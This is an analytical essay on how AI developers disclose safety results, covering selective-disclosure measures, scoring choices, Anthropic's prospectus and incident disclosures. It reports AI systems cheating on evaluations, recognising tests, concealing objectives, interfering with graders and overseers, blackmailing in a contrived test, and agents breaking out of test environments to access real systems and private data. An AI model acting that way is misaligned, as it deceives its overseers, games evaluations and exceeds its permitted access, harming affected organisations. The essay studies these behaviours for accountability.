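A developer can disclose most of its results and still hide most of the danger if it leaves out the serious results. Christopher Marquis, Michael Toffel and Yanhua Zhou devised a measure of this for environmental reporting in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (2016). They calculated the share of relevant indicators, such as emissions of a particular pollutant, that a company disclosed, then recalculated it with each indicator weighted by the environmental damage it represented. The company's selective disclosure is the first figure minus the second. A large positive number means the company disclosed a lot about minor harms and little about major ones.

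A hypothetical AI developer has ten safety indicators. Seven concern mild problems, such as rude answers, and have a weight of 1 each. The other three concern severe problems, such as help with biological weapons, and have a weight of 5 each. The developer publishes only the seven mild indicators, so it has disclosed 70% of its indicators. The total weight is 7 + 15 = 22, so its weighted share is 7 ÷ 22, or 32%. Selective disclosure is the difference between the two shares, 70 − 32 = 38 percentage points. If the developer published only the severe indicators, the result would be 30 − 68 = −38.

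The answer depends heavily on how much worse the severe problems are:

| Weight of each severe indicator | Simple share disclosed | Weighted share disclosed | Selective disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 0 points |
| 2 | 70% | 54% | 16 points |
| 5 | 70% | 32% | 38 points |
| 20 | 70% | 10% | 60 points |

None of the reviews of AI documents described above calculates this measure. Marquis and colleagues could use estimates of environmental damage from a data company, Trucost, which included harms that companies had not reported. Nobody has comparable estimates for AI. Reviewers might agree that help with a biological weapon matters more than a rude answer, but they would struggle to agree whether it matters 20 times or a million times more.

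The measure would also miss selective disclosure within one category. If a developer ran ten equally serious tests and published only the five with the best scores, the simple and weighted shares would both be 50%, so the measure would show no selective disclosure.

Marquis and colleagues applied their measure to 2004–2007 data on 4,750 listed companies in 45 countries. Companies that did more environmental damage were less selective in what they disclosed, particularly in countries where they faced more scrutiny and exposure to global norms. This fits the theory that companies can hide less when outsiders already have a good idea of what there is to find. By analogy, the most closely watched AI developers should be less selective than obscure ones. The high information-sharing grades for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are consistent with this, but they don't measure whether the companies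 left out their worst results.

### How scoring choices move a figure

News articles such as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) emphasised that no company did better than a C+ in the 2026 AI Safety Index. That result depends on rounding, because Anthropic scored 2.66 and a B- starts at 2.7. The published grades are consistent with always rounding down. Rounding to the nearest grade would give Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+ and xAI a D-. The institute's report gives OpenAI a C in its tables and a C+ in one sentence.

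Which documents a reviewer reads can matter even more. In *ES-Trace*, Xu, Wang and Tan (2026) studied what the publishers of 26 code-writing models disclosed about ethical sourcing, such as workers' pay and the origin of training data. The average score was 1.77 out of 5 when they read only the model cards, and 2.82 when they also read the documents the cards referred to. The apparent trend also reversed. Among large changes between releases, the cards alone showed 14 declines in disclosure and 7 improvements, while the wider set of documents showed 7 declines and 16 improvements. Although the study did not cover dangerous capabilities, the same problem could affect a review of Google DeepMind, which spread its case for Gemini 3 Pro over three documents.

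Chae and colleagues left Alibaba's usage policy for its Qwen models out of their count because neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Counting these models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, as having a policy would have raised the share of models with one from 21.2% to 40.4%. Leaving the policy out makes sense if the aim is to measure what a user would see rather than what developers have written.

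METR met the problem in an extreme form when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Its time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes half the time. But Sol often cheated by breaking the rules of a task or exploiting a loophole in it. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. R&D World reported how the result changed with the treatment of those attempts:

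| How METR treated cheating | Sol's time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

At 11.3 hours, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. At 270 hours, it was far ahead of both. Discarding the cheating gave an estimate of about 71 hours, but it removed data on some of the longest and most informative tasks, and the uncertainty range ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. The test was already near its limit, since only five of its 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

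METR published all three results and said it did not consider any of them robust. A developer that ran the same test privately could have published whichever figure suited it and defended the rule that produced it. It might also have left out the rate of cheating, which is arguably the more important safety result.

It also matters whom a company chooses to do the scoring. In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which tracks how much of its AI research and development Claude does. By this measure, Claude led under 1% of the work in February and 26% in August, under human supervision. The index is relevant to safety because Anthropic's framework includes a threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic acknowledged using its own models to rate the work.

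A model that rates its own contribution might overstate it. If it wrongly credited Claude with one in ten tasks that people had led, a true share of 18% would appear as 26%. But a constant bias of that size can't explain the rise, because it would have produced a figure of at least 10% in February, when Anthropic reported less than 1%. A growing bias could explain it, for example if Anthropic changed the rating model or if the later work was harder to classify. Outside raters could check for this by scoring the same sample of tasks from both months.

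### Safety scores that mostly measured ability

Even a complete and accurate score may measure something other than safety. Richard Ren and colleagues argued this in *Safetywashing* (2024), a study of the standard tests researchers used at the time. Safetywashing means presenting work or figures as evidence of safety when they show little about it. For dozens of models, the team combined scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning into one measure of ability and compared it with scores on safety tests.

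Many of the safety scores rose closely with general ability and with the amount of computing power used in training. A developer could therefore raise a model's safety score by making it more capable, and claim progress on safety without having done any safety work. The choice of formula again affected the results. One common measure of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy also improves when the model gets more answers right, so it rose with ability. Another measure, which assesses only the match between confidence and accuracy, tracked ability much less closely.

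The models in that study are now several generations old, and in newer results safety more often fails to rise with ability. GPT-5.6 Sol was among the most capable models of its time and cheated the most in METR's tests. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker that Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched in December 2026 with 17 tests of its own. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited loopholes to get a good score in 0.8% of cases, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Yet Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant to prompt injection. Attackers compromised it within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time.

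A single general ability would not easily produce such different rankings. This suggests some current tests measure something other than general ability, although Gray Swan did not repeat the 2024 team's calculation. A developer could still safetywash by advertising the tests on which it does well. One of the Future of Life Institute's experts accused companies of presenting their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences were marginal for the largest risks.

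### The reviewers' own aims

The people who score developers also have views about what developers should do. The Future of Life Institute's information-sharing grade depends partly on whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could publish every test result and still oppose that prohibition, so the second criterion measures agreement with a policy more than openness. The institute publishes the evidence its experts saw, so readers can dispute the grades, but it keeps each expert's grades confidential.

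The reviews are also less independent of one another than they look. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its section on safety frameworks, although its own experts did the grading. Both reviews ranked Anthropic's framework first, partly on the basis of the same evidence. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from an earlier proposal that some of them had helped write, so companies lost marks for departing from the reviewers' own idea of good risk management.

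Ties to industry could have the opposite effect. Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter has also chaired OpenAI's safety committee, and an OpenAI model came first in Gray Swan's test of loophole-seeking. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests and controls the findings. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication, because METR had seen sensitive information. METR disclosed this condition at the top of the post, but readers can't tell whether OpenAI asked for changes.

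Under most of these scoring methods, companies also score higher when they write more. A framework that mentions a practice usually scores higher than one that does not, and a longer card is likely to contain more safety-related words. A developer could therefore raise its score by adding harmless detail while leaving out its most worrying result. Samadi warned that length can make a document harder to follow, and recommended a clearer link between evidence and conclusion instead of more pages.

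### Reasons for leaving things out

Reviewers can see that a result is missing, but they usually can't tell why. When xAI publishes nothing on whether its model can do AI research, it may have run no test, run one and disliked the result, or considered the result too sensitive. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor safety practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. For the first time, xAI did not return the institute's survey, so its fall from fourth place to seventh in the institute's ranking may partly reflect missing answers.

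Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, set out the main reasons a developer might give for silence about models that it uses internally:

- **Misuse.** Details of safeguards could help attackers, or a misaligned model, get round them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls the conflict between openness and this danger the "transparency-security trade-off".
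- **Trade secrets.** The share of computing power that a company spends on internal work could tell rivals that it is about to train a new model.
- **Immature or expensive tests.** Some tests of AI agents are difficult to run reliably and need a lot of computing power, and the best models may soon score too close to the maximum for the results to tell readers much.
- **Reputation.** Disclosing that a model works with little human oversight could attract criticism from the public or regulators.

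Charnock and colleagues argue that developers can deal with most of these concerns without staying silent, by publishing a summary, delaying publication until a product is out, or giving the details privately to a regulator or auditor. They also doubt that testing is too much of a burden, since developers already report several of the same tests when they release a model. The exception is reputation, because a summary reduces the embarrassment but a regulator who sees the full details may still object to them.

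The frameworks' scores give a rough indication of how much these reasons explain. If immature methods were the main problem, even the best companies should score poorly. That is roughly the case for risk analysis, where a company that copied every good practice would score only 39%. In governance, copying the best existing practices would bring a company to 75%, but the median company scored 20%. Many companies don't name the executive who can stop a release, although doing so would not help anyone build a weapon and would reveal very little to competitors. Concerns about misuse, trade secrets and immature tests can't easily explain that omission. Some companies may have such an executive and have never thought to mention it, while others may prefer not to say who would be responsible if something went wrong.

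## What the same company tells investors and the public

Outsiders usually can't tell why a developer left a result out of a document, but comparing two documents from the same company narrows the possible reasons. When Anthropic writes to investors and to the public in the same months, it knows the same facts about its models, so ignorance can't explain why a fact appears in only one of the documents. Fear of helping criminals can't explain it either, because anyone can read both. The remaining explanations are mostly what each audience wants to know and what it can do to the company if the company misleads it.

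Investors have the strongest legal recourse when a company's disclosures mislead them. Under Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the prospectus misstated a material fact or left out one that the law required. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The buyers don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, and they can sue over silence alone, which Rule 10b-5 mostly permits. A customer who relied on a misleading system card has no equally simple claim.

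The threat of lawsuits matters because no regulator vouches for the prospectus. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the usual notice that neither the SEC nor any other regulator has judged whether the prospectus is accurate or adequate.

### Ninety-three pages of risks

Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October 2026. Risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press story on Boston 25 News. SpaceX's prospectus had 38 pages of risk factors out of more than 250, although it covered rockets and satellites as well as xAI.

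Many of the risks in Anthropic's IPO filing would appear in any technology company's, such as strong competitors, scarce computing power and reliance on a few large customers. Anthropic also listed risks specific to AI, warning that its models might develop too fast for it to put adequate safeguards in place and that an accident at another developer could turn the public against the whole industry. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, the company also raised the question of whether its models might be sentient, and listed the regulation that could follow as a commercial risk.

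Anthropic (2026) sent the SEC a confidential draft of its IPO filing on 1 June, and Reuters obtained a draft in September. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, reported that the draft had about 80 pages of risk factors and warned about models that resist shutdown, conceal information or behave in ways "resembling blackmail". Reporters found that the warnings about shutdown and blackmail were still in the public October version. SEC staff review such drafts, so removing the warnings before publication would have been awkward.

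Before a sale, a company can speak to large investors separately in a series of presentations called a roadshow. According to Anthropic's *Announcements*, its roadshow began on 10 November, the day after it released Mythos 5.2. If Anthropic described its models' power differently to investors, as the two-audience model predicts, it is more likely to have done so in the roadshow than in a public filing.

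### Models that notice they are being tested

In the September draft, Anthropic told investors that models' possible awareness of its tests "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", Wang and Soni reported. In the October filing, it warned that models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

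The public had been reading figures on models' awareness of tests for a year. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in autumn 2025, showed signs of recognising a test in about 13% of the transcripts from one automated assessment, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic wrote that it couldn't rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception, as quoted in Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. For Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, the company reported about 30% more comments suggesting test awareness than for Claude Opus 4.6, according to hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness*. In its August risk report, Anthropic listed as a limitation the possibility that test awareness was more common than it believed.

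Investors and the public got much the same warning, though the conclusion given to investors was blunter and the system cards included rates. In 2025 Anthropic said that test-awareness did not undermine its view that Sonnet 4.5 was safe, which sounds milder than "a significant limitation", the phrase investors read. But the two statements were made a year apart, and the models changed in between, so the difference in wording may not be due to the difference in audience.

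The published rates of test awareness don't show how far to distrust a safety score. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of tests, but never when it knows it is being tested. If it knows in 13% of tests, its rate in the rest is 2 ÷ 0.87, or 2.3%, which is barely higher. If it knows in 90% of them, the rate in the rest is 20%. Anthropic's figures count only the cases in which the model voiced its suspicion, so the true share could be much higher than 13%. To correct the score, a reader would need an estimate of how often the model knows it is being tested but doesn't say so.

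### The break-ins

Anthropic has described its models' break-ins to at least four audiences. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports what it told investors. Its account to Congress comes from a letter. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's policy positions, cited the letter in a list of complaints that thezvi reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

| Main readers | Document | What Anthropic told them |
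|---|---|---|
| Other developers and the public | Incident report, July | Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, and other developers should search their own records |
| The public | Risk report, August | Greater uncertainty after the incidents was a reason to raise a risk rating from "very low" to "low" |
| Congress | Letter | The incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals |
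| Investors | Prospectus, October | Four models had gained access to real systems, in sessions of roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work |

Anthropic also told investors that one early model had found a password and used it to gain administrator access, collect more credentials, change settings and read a person's private information. These details help an investor estimate what a lawsuit might cost. The company blamed a configuration error by an outside testing partner and said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

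These accounts don't contradict each other on the facts, but a reader would draw different conclusions from them. A misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet, but not why one of them then changed settings on a real system. The models had been told they were offline, however, and may have thought the target was part of the exercise. Judging by the one sentence Calvin quoted, the most reassuring account went to Congress, which could restrict the company. Anthropic later walked back the letter.

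### What could go wrong, and how likely it is

The August risk report and the October prospectus both cover the danger that Anthropic's models might secretly work against the company. In the risk report, Anthropic argues for a conclusion over more than 60 pages, using numbered claims and giving a likelihood for most of them. For example, it calls it "unlikely" that its models have strong covert abilities, and "very unlikely" that they have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects everything they do.

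In its prospectus, Anthropic acknowledges problems instead of making that argument. It told investors that its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. It said that models, including its own, had tried to interfere with the systems that grade or oversee them, and that its monitoring doesn't cover every deployment and might miss subtle misconduct. The passages that Nolan and IBTimes UK quoted include no estimate of how likely any of this is to cause serious harm.

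Someone who read only those passages in the prospectus would probably be more alarmed than someone who read the risk report, and would know less about what Anthropic believes. Legal liability could explain the difference. Investors could sue over an assurance of low risk in a prospectus if it proved wrong, whereas a warning protects the company. In the risk report, Anthropic has to judge how serious the danger is in order to justify continuing.

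Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the reassuring argument for METR, an outside group, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal copy of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers said they changed none of their conclusions. According to thezvi, METR questioned Anthropic's method but agreed that the risk was low.

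### The missing figure for safety spending

In the September draft, Anthropic described its safety work as "resource-intensive" and the returns on it as uncertain, but Wang and Soni found no statement of how much the company spent on it. The Associated Press and CBS News mentioned no such figure when they covered the October filing, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that Anthropic didn't add one.

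Wang and Soni also reported a figure that Anthropic had given outside the prospectus earlier in September. In one sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of the company's computing for AI research. The figure is unflattering, so disclosing it is some evidence of the company's candour. But it is hard to use because it covers only one week and leaves out safety researchers' salaries and the computing power that serves customers. It also depends on what Anthropic counts as safety work, since training a model to follow instructions can make it both safer and easier to sell.

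To turn the percentage into money, a reader would need to know how much the company spent on computing, what share went to research, and whether the July week was typical. Anthropic spent more on computing in the first half of 2026 than the $7.3 billion it spent in all of 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi. If research took between 30% and 70% of $7.3 billion, and the July week was typical, safety computing would have cost between about $130 million and $310 million in half a year.

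Even the higher amount is small beside Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments. The amended prospectus of early November puts these at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, Financial Express reported. An investor could reasonably consider $310 million too little to affect the value of the shares, in which case it might not be material, regardless of what it reveals about danger. A member of the public who wants to know how seriously the company takes safety would probably find it one of the most useful numbers Anthropic could publish.

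### SpaceX and the older listed companies

xAI got a D for information sharing in the July AI Safety Index, so its owner's prospectus had more room to add something. In that filing, SpaceX told investors that Grok, xAI's chatbot, has a "Spicy" mode for images and an "Unhinged" mode for voice, and that both present heightened risks. It listed sexual images of people who hadn't consented, misinformation and attention from regulators among them. The company offers these modes to users as a way to get more candid and less restrained output. Investors thus learned that SpaceX itself considers them riskier than its standard products. The passage gives no rate at which either mode produces harmful material, so it helps an investor think about lawsuits more than it helps a parent decide whether to allow the product.

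Companies that have been publicly traded for many years describe AI risks to investors in their annual reports, usually in general terms. Microsoft's report for the year to June 2024 included warnings about flawed training methods, biased data and harmful output. Meta's for 2024 included bias, toxicity and cybersecurity among the risks of its AI work. Neither gave scores from dangerous-capability tests. Meta's later report on Muse Spark was far more specific, and put the model in a high-risk category for chemistry and biology before safeguards. The two Meta documents describe different generations of models, so timing explains part of the difference. But annual reports will always fall behind in an industry that releases several models a year.

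Between those reports, a US-listed company files a current report, or Form 8-K, when something important happens. In one count of 7,856 such reports that mentioned AI, safety rarely featured. Most of the companies filing them presumably use AI but don't develop it, so they would have few safety results to report. The form is also poorly suited to safety reporting. Its item for cybersecurity incidents concerns threats to the company's own systems and data, so a developer whose model broke into somebody else's systems would have to decide whether the event was important enough to investors to report under another heading.

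### Candour or protection against lawsuits

Wang and Soni wrote that few companies, if any, had warned investors that their technology might cause human extinction. The website The State of AI argued that Anthropic's warning is more significant because it appears in a prospectus, where the company is legally liable for what it tells people deciding whether to buy. For years before that, talk of catastrophe had carried little risk for Anthropic and had set it apart from its rivals.

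The law punishes missing warnings much more than unnecessary ones, which weakens this argument. Suppose an unnecessary warning costs a company $1 million in bad publicity, while omitting a necessary one leads to a $1 billion lawsuit. The company should then include every warning with more than a 0.1% chance of being needed, and its readers will learn little from the length of the list. Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks.

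SpaceX faced the same law and wrote 38 pages, so fear of lawsuits can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic's earlier public statements may account for some of the difference, because they may have obliged it to be candid with investors too. Nolan reported that its chief executive has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. If Anthropic had then sold shares without mentioning the danger, investors who later lost money could have quoted him in court.

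The same pressure could make Anthropic quieter. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, notes that the company lists its own public statements about AI risk as a danger because they "may be used against us in litigation". A lawyer who took that seriously would advise executives to say less on stage and put less in system cards.

Statements about what has already happened are better evidence of candour than statements about what could happen. The disclosures about the four models that entered real systems and the gaps in monitoring describe what has happened, while the warning about blackmail describes what could. IBTimes UK reported that Anthropic presented the warning as a concern about advanced future systems, not a claim about how Claude behaves now. Yet Anthropic had already reported, in its May 2025 system card for Claude 4, that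 Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail a fictional engineer in 84% of the runs of one contrived test.

This also matters legally, since a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has happened. In 2021 a US appeals court revived a suit against Alphabet on that ground, over a privacy flaw in its Google+ social network. Anthropic's position is easier to defend because the blackmail took place in a fictional scenario, the model is now several generations old, and the company published the result itself.

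### Extinction without a number

A long filing can still understate risks. thezvi, who read the filing closely, concluded that Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. He complained that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treated aligning Anthropic's models as mostly routine.

The quoted passages support his point about the wording. Anthropic told investors that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but not whether the company shared those concerns. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team there, has been more direct. He wrote in September that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as quoted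 by Davis in *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*. Hubinger was giving his own opinion, and Anthropic may have no agreed estimate to publish, but it could still have told investors that senior staff hold such views and given their estimates.

Business journalists had expected a blunter warning. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* offered a mock risk factor saying there was no guarantee that the company's products would not cause the collapse of civilisation. Anthropic's actual wording ties the danger more to circumstances, such as people misusing or weaponising AI systems, or letting them act with a high degree of autonomy.

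Investors have an unusual reason not to press for an estimate of extinction risk. As thezvi remarked, if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and its bonds will perform identically. Every other investment will too, so a 10% chance of extinction gives a buyer no reason to prefer one company's shares to another's. A test based on what matters to investors as investors therefore handles this risk worse than any other. The buyer has every reason to care about it as a human being, but the prospectus is written for investors.

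Anthropic also describes its own pace differently to different audiences. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to pace development of the most capable models. In the draft that Reuters saw later that month, Anthropic told investors that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases was inherent to staying at the frontier. thezvi interpreted the October filing to mean that the company would not slow down alone. The two positions are compatible if every developer slows together, as Amodei proposed, but someone who read only one document would get a one-sided view of the company's plans. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next models, which suggests that it was willing to accept some delay once it had sold its shares.

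### Harm to shareholders and harm to everyone else

Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, objects that the prospectus presents each harm only as a risk to Anthropic. He doesn't dispute that it covers many dangers, including lost jobs and rogue agents. With the charity Oxfam, he keeps a register of 103 AI risks, sorted partly by who was harmed. He compared the register with the prospectus and found that Anthropic mentioned people's overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentioned that they might lose their skills.

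The gap between shareholders' losses and the public's is widest for the largest harms. Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover. Shareholders could lose their investment in such an incident, but they can't lose more than that. If an uninsured company worth $1 trillion causes $5 trillion of damage, its shareholders lose at most $1 trillion and the victims bear at least $4 trillion. In a document about shareholders' losses, a $5 trillion disaster would therefore look no worse than a $1 trillion one. Members of the public can still learn from the passage that there may be nobody able to compensate them.

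The law requires a prospectus to describe risks to investors, so it would be unfair to blame Anthropic for focusing on them. Chakravorti accepts this and proposes that the company also publish a "Public Risk Statement" on the risks its products pose to everyone else. In it, the company would state who checks an AI system's work and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule the system.

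Anthropic already publishes something close to a second document. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) goes beyond what Delaware requires of public benefit corporations, because the company has made it public and promises a new edition every year. Daniela Amodei posted her foreword on 21 October, five days before the prospectus appeared. She wrote that she wouldn't expect anyone to take the company's progress on faith, and promised "concrete proof".

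The report runs to about 20 pages and has five parts, called pillars. The first, "The technical problems of AI safety are solved", takes up three pages. The others concern safety practices across the industry, democracy, prosperity and the sharing of AI's benefits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has power over the board, adds a closing commentary, so readers hear from more than the company's managers.

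Many of the figures in the foreword describe how useful Claude is. Security workers used it to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and the World Health Organization's Africa office used it to cut the time needed for an Ebola outbreak report from as much as a day to under an hour. These uses benefit the public, but readers can learn little from them about how dangerous the models are. The safety pillar includes at least one unflattering admission, which Davis quotes: safeguards against misuse sometimes block legitimate researchers, and verifying a researcher can take days or weeks.

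Chakravorti criticizes Anthropic's disclosures as a public benefit corporation for describing effort and not results. Results would be hard to report for the first pillar because its heading names a finished state. Hubinger's remarks a month earlier suggest that the company is far from reaching that state, but readers can't measure how far without intermediate targets. The August risk report could supply some, such as the rating for catastrophic misalignment and the share of internal work that monitoring covers. Anthropic could commit to publishing those figures in every annual edition, even when they get worse.

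## Cases of withheld, late and self-critical disclosure

Comparing a company's prospectus with its system card shows how its account varies with the reader. Individual cases also show when the company learned something, whom it told first and what prompted it to publish. Most disputes in 2025 were about system cards published late or not at all, while most in 2026 were about incidents.

### Missing system cards

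Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, promoting it as its most capable model yet, but published nothing about its safety testing (Fortune, 2025). *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by the campaign group PauseAI, gives a timeline of what followed. On 3 April, Gemini's head of product told TechCrunch that Google had published no model card because it considered the release "experimental". Google published a card on 16 April that didn't mention outside testing. Twelve days later, it added that third parties had tested the model, but didn't name them.

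*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the card was six pages long and that a fuller report followed in late June. That August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking commitments it had signed in 2024 to publish risk assessments and say whether governments had helped to test its models. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that testers including the UK AI Security Institute had examined the model. But it told TIME that the institute had received the model only after 25 March, too late to affect the decision to let the public use it.

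OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card and said it would not publish one because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", according to a TechCrunch report excerpted by AllSides (2025). Other OpenAI models did outperform it on many benchmarks, which is a fair reason not to repeat dangerous-capability tests that OpenAI had already run on a stronger model. Safeguards should still be tested, because a weaker model can be easier to misuse.

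OpenAI later reported on at least some incremental updates. For GPT-5.1, it published an addendum to an existing system card with new baseline scores, including results for users who show signs of mania or emotional dependence on ChatGPT. But GPT-5.1 updated the company's main model, so the addendum doesn't show how OpenAI would report on a lesser model.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, also without a system card. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said publicly that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, so outsiders knew that it had results. xAI published a model card in August. Dye's model predicts that a company will find it harder to stay silent in this position. Safety researchers at rival developers had also criticised xAI, though, and their criticism may have mattered more.

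Google and xAI both published within about six weeks, which suggests they were slow rather than trying to bury a result for good. But customers and journalists are most interested in a model during its first weeks, and Google could advertise its benchmark scores throughout that time. Google's and OpenAI's explanations also relied on labels the companies chose themselves. A company that promises to report on every major release can avoid reporting by calling a release experimental, so the lawmakers asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it.

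### How five incidents became public

In 2026, models from at least four developers got into other organisations' systems during tests.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found out | When it told those affected | When the public learned | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
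| OpenAI and Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Meta | No date given | Probably by late July | No date given | By 26 August | Meta |
| Google and three companies | May | Late July | No date given | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal |

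OpenAI (2026) published its first account of the Hugging Face breach one day after finding that its own models were responsible, but it had much less choice about disclosing this than that speed suggests. Hugging Face had announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to Forlini's (2026) *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI discovered its own role on 20 July, when it asked for help cancelling some Hugging Face credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. If OpenAI had then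 stayed silent, it would have been concealing its role in an attack already reported to law enforcement.

On 26 August, five weeks after its July statement, OpenAI published a technical report containing less flattering facts that the statement had not included. In late May, an internal team had noticed models reaching the internet from a test environment. After another alert on 27 June, on-call staff decided that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI may have needed the time to investigate, but it was also under pressure. Executives at other AI companies had demanded more details (Fortune, 2026), and 15 US states had told OpenAI to preserve its documents.

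OpenAI gave the safety research groups METR and Redwood Research about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and asked them to look only at 7–13 July. The groups could therefore check OpenAI's account of the attack, but not of the warnings that staff had missed in May and June.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI took much longer to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach. Early on 19 June Australian time (18 June in the US), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending for an internal test retrieved non-public data from a Medicare statistics portal. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI reviewed billions of test and training runs, and it had recorded the Medicare incident by 12 August. On 10 September it e-mailed the agency that runs the portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* takes these dates from almost 100 pages of government messages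 released in November.

Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September after speaking to Sam Altman, and called the delay and the manner of OpenAI's notice unacceptable, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that OpenAI attributed the gap of at least four weeks between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts". The government said the agent had accessed no personal information, and ministers called the impact minor. That makes a short delay easier to excuse, but the government couldn't judge the impact for itself until OpenAI told it about the breach.

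The Australian side was slow too. OpenAI's e-mail went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and the agency didn't notice it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the e-mail arrived. On 18 September, when OpenAI had just started publishing reports of other incidents, the agency's head of information security said he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing about Medicare "without mutual agreement". An organisation may ask for this because it wants time to repair its systems before criminals hear about the flaws, because it is embarrassed, or both. In either case, the public hears later, and the developer is not the only one to blame for its silence.

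### Anthropic and Google in the same week

Anthropic and Google both used the testing firm Irregular, and both learned in late July that a mistake in a test had let their models into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic disclosed this within a week. Google waited about seven weeks and confirmed the incidents only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them, according to The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*.

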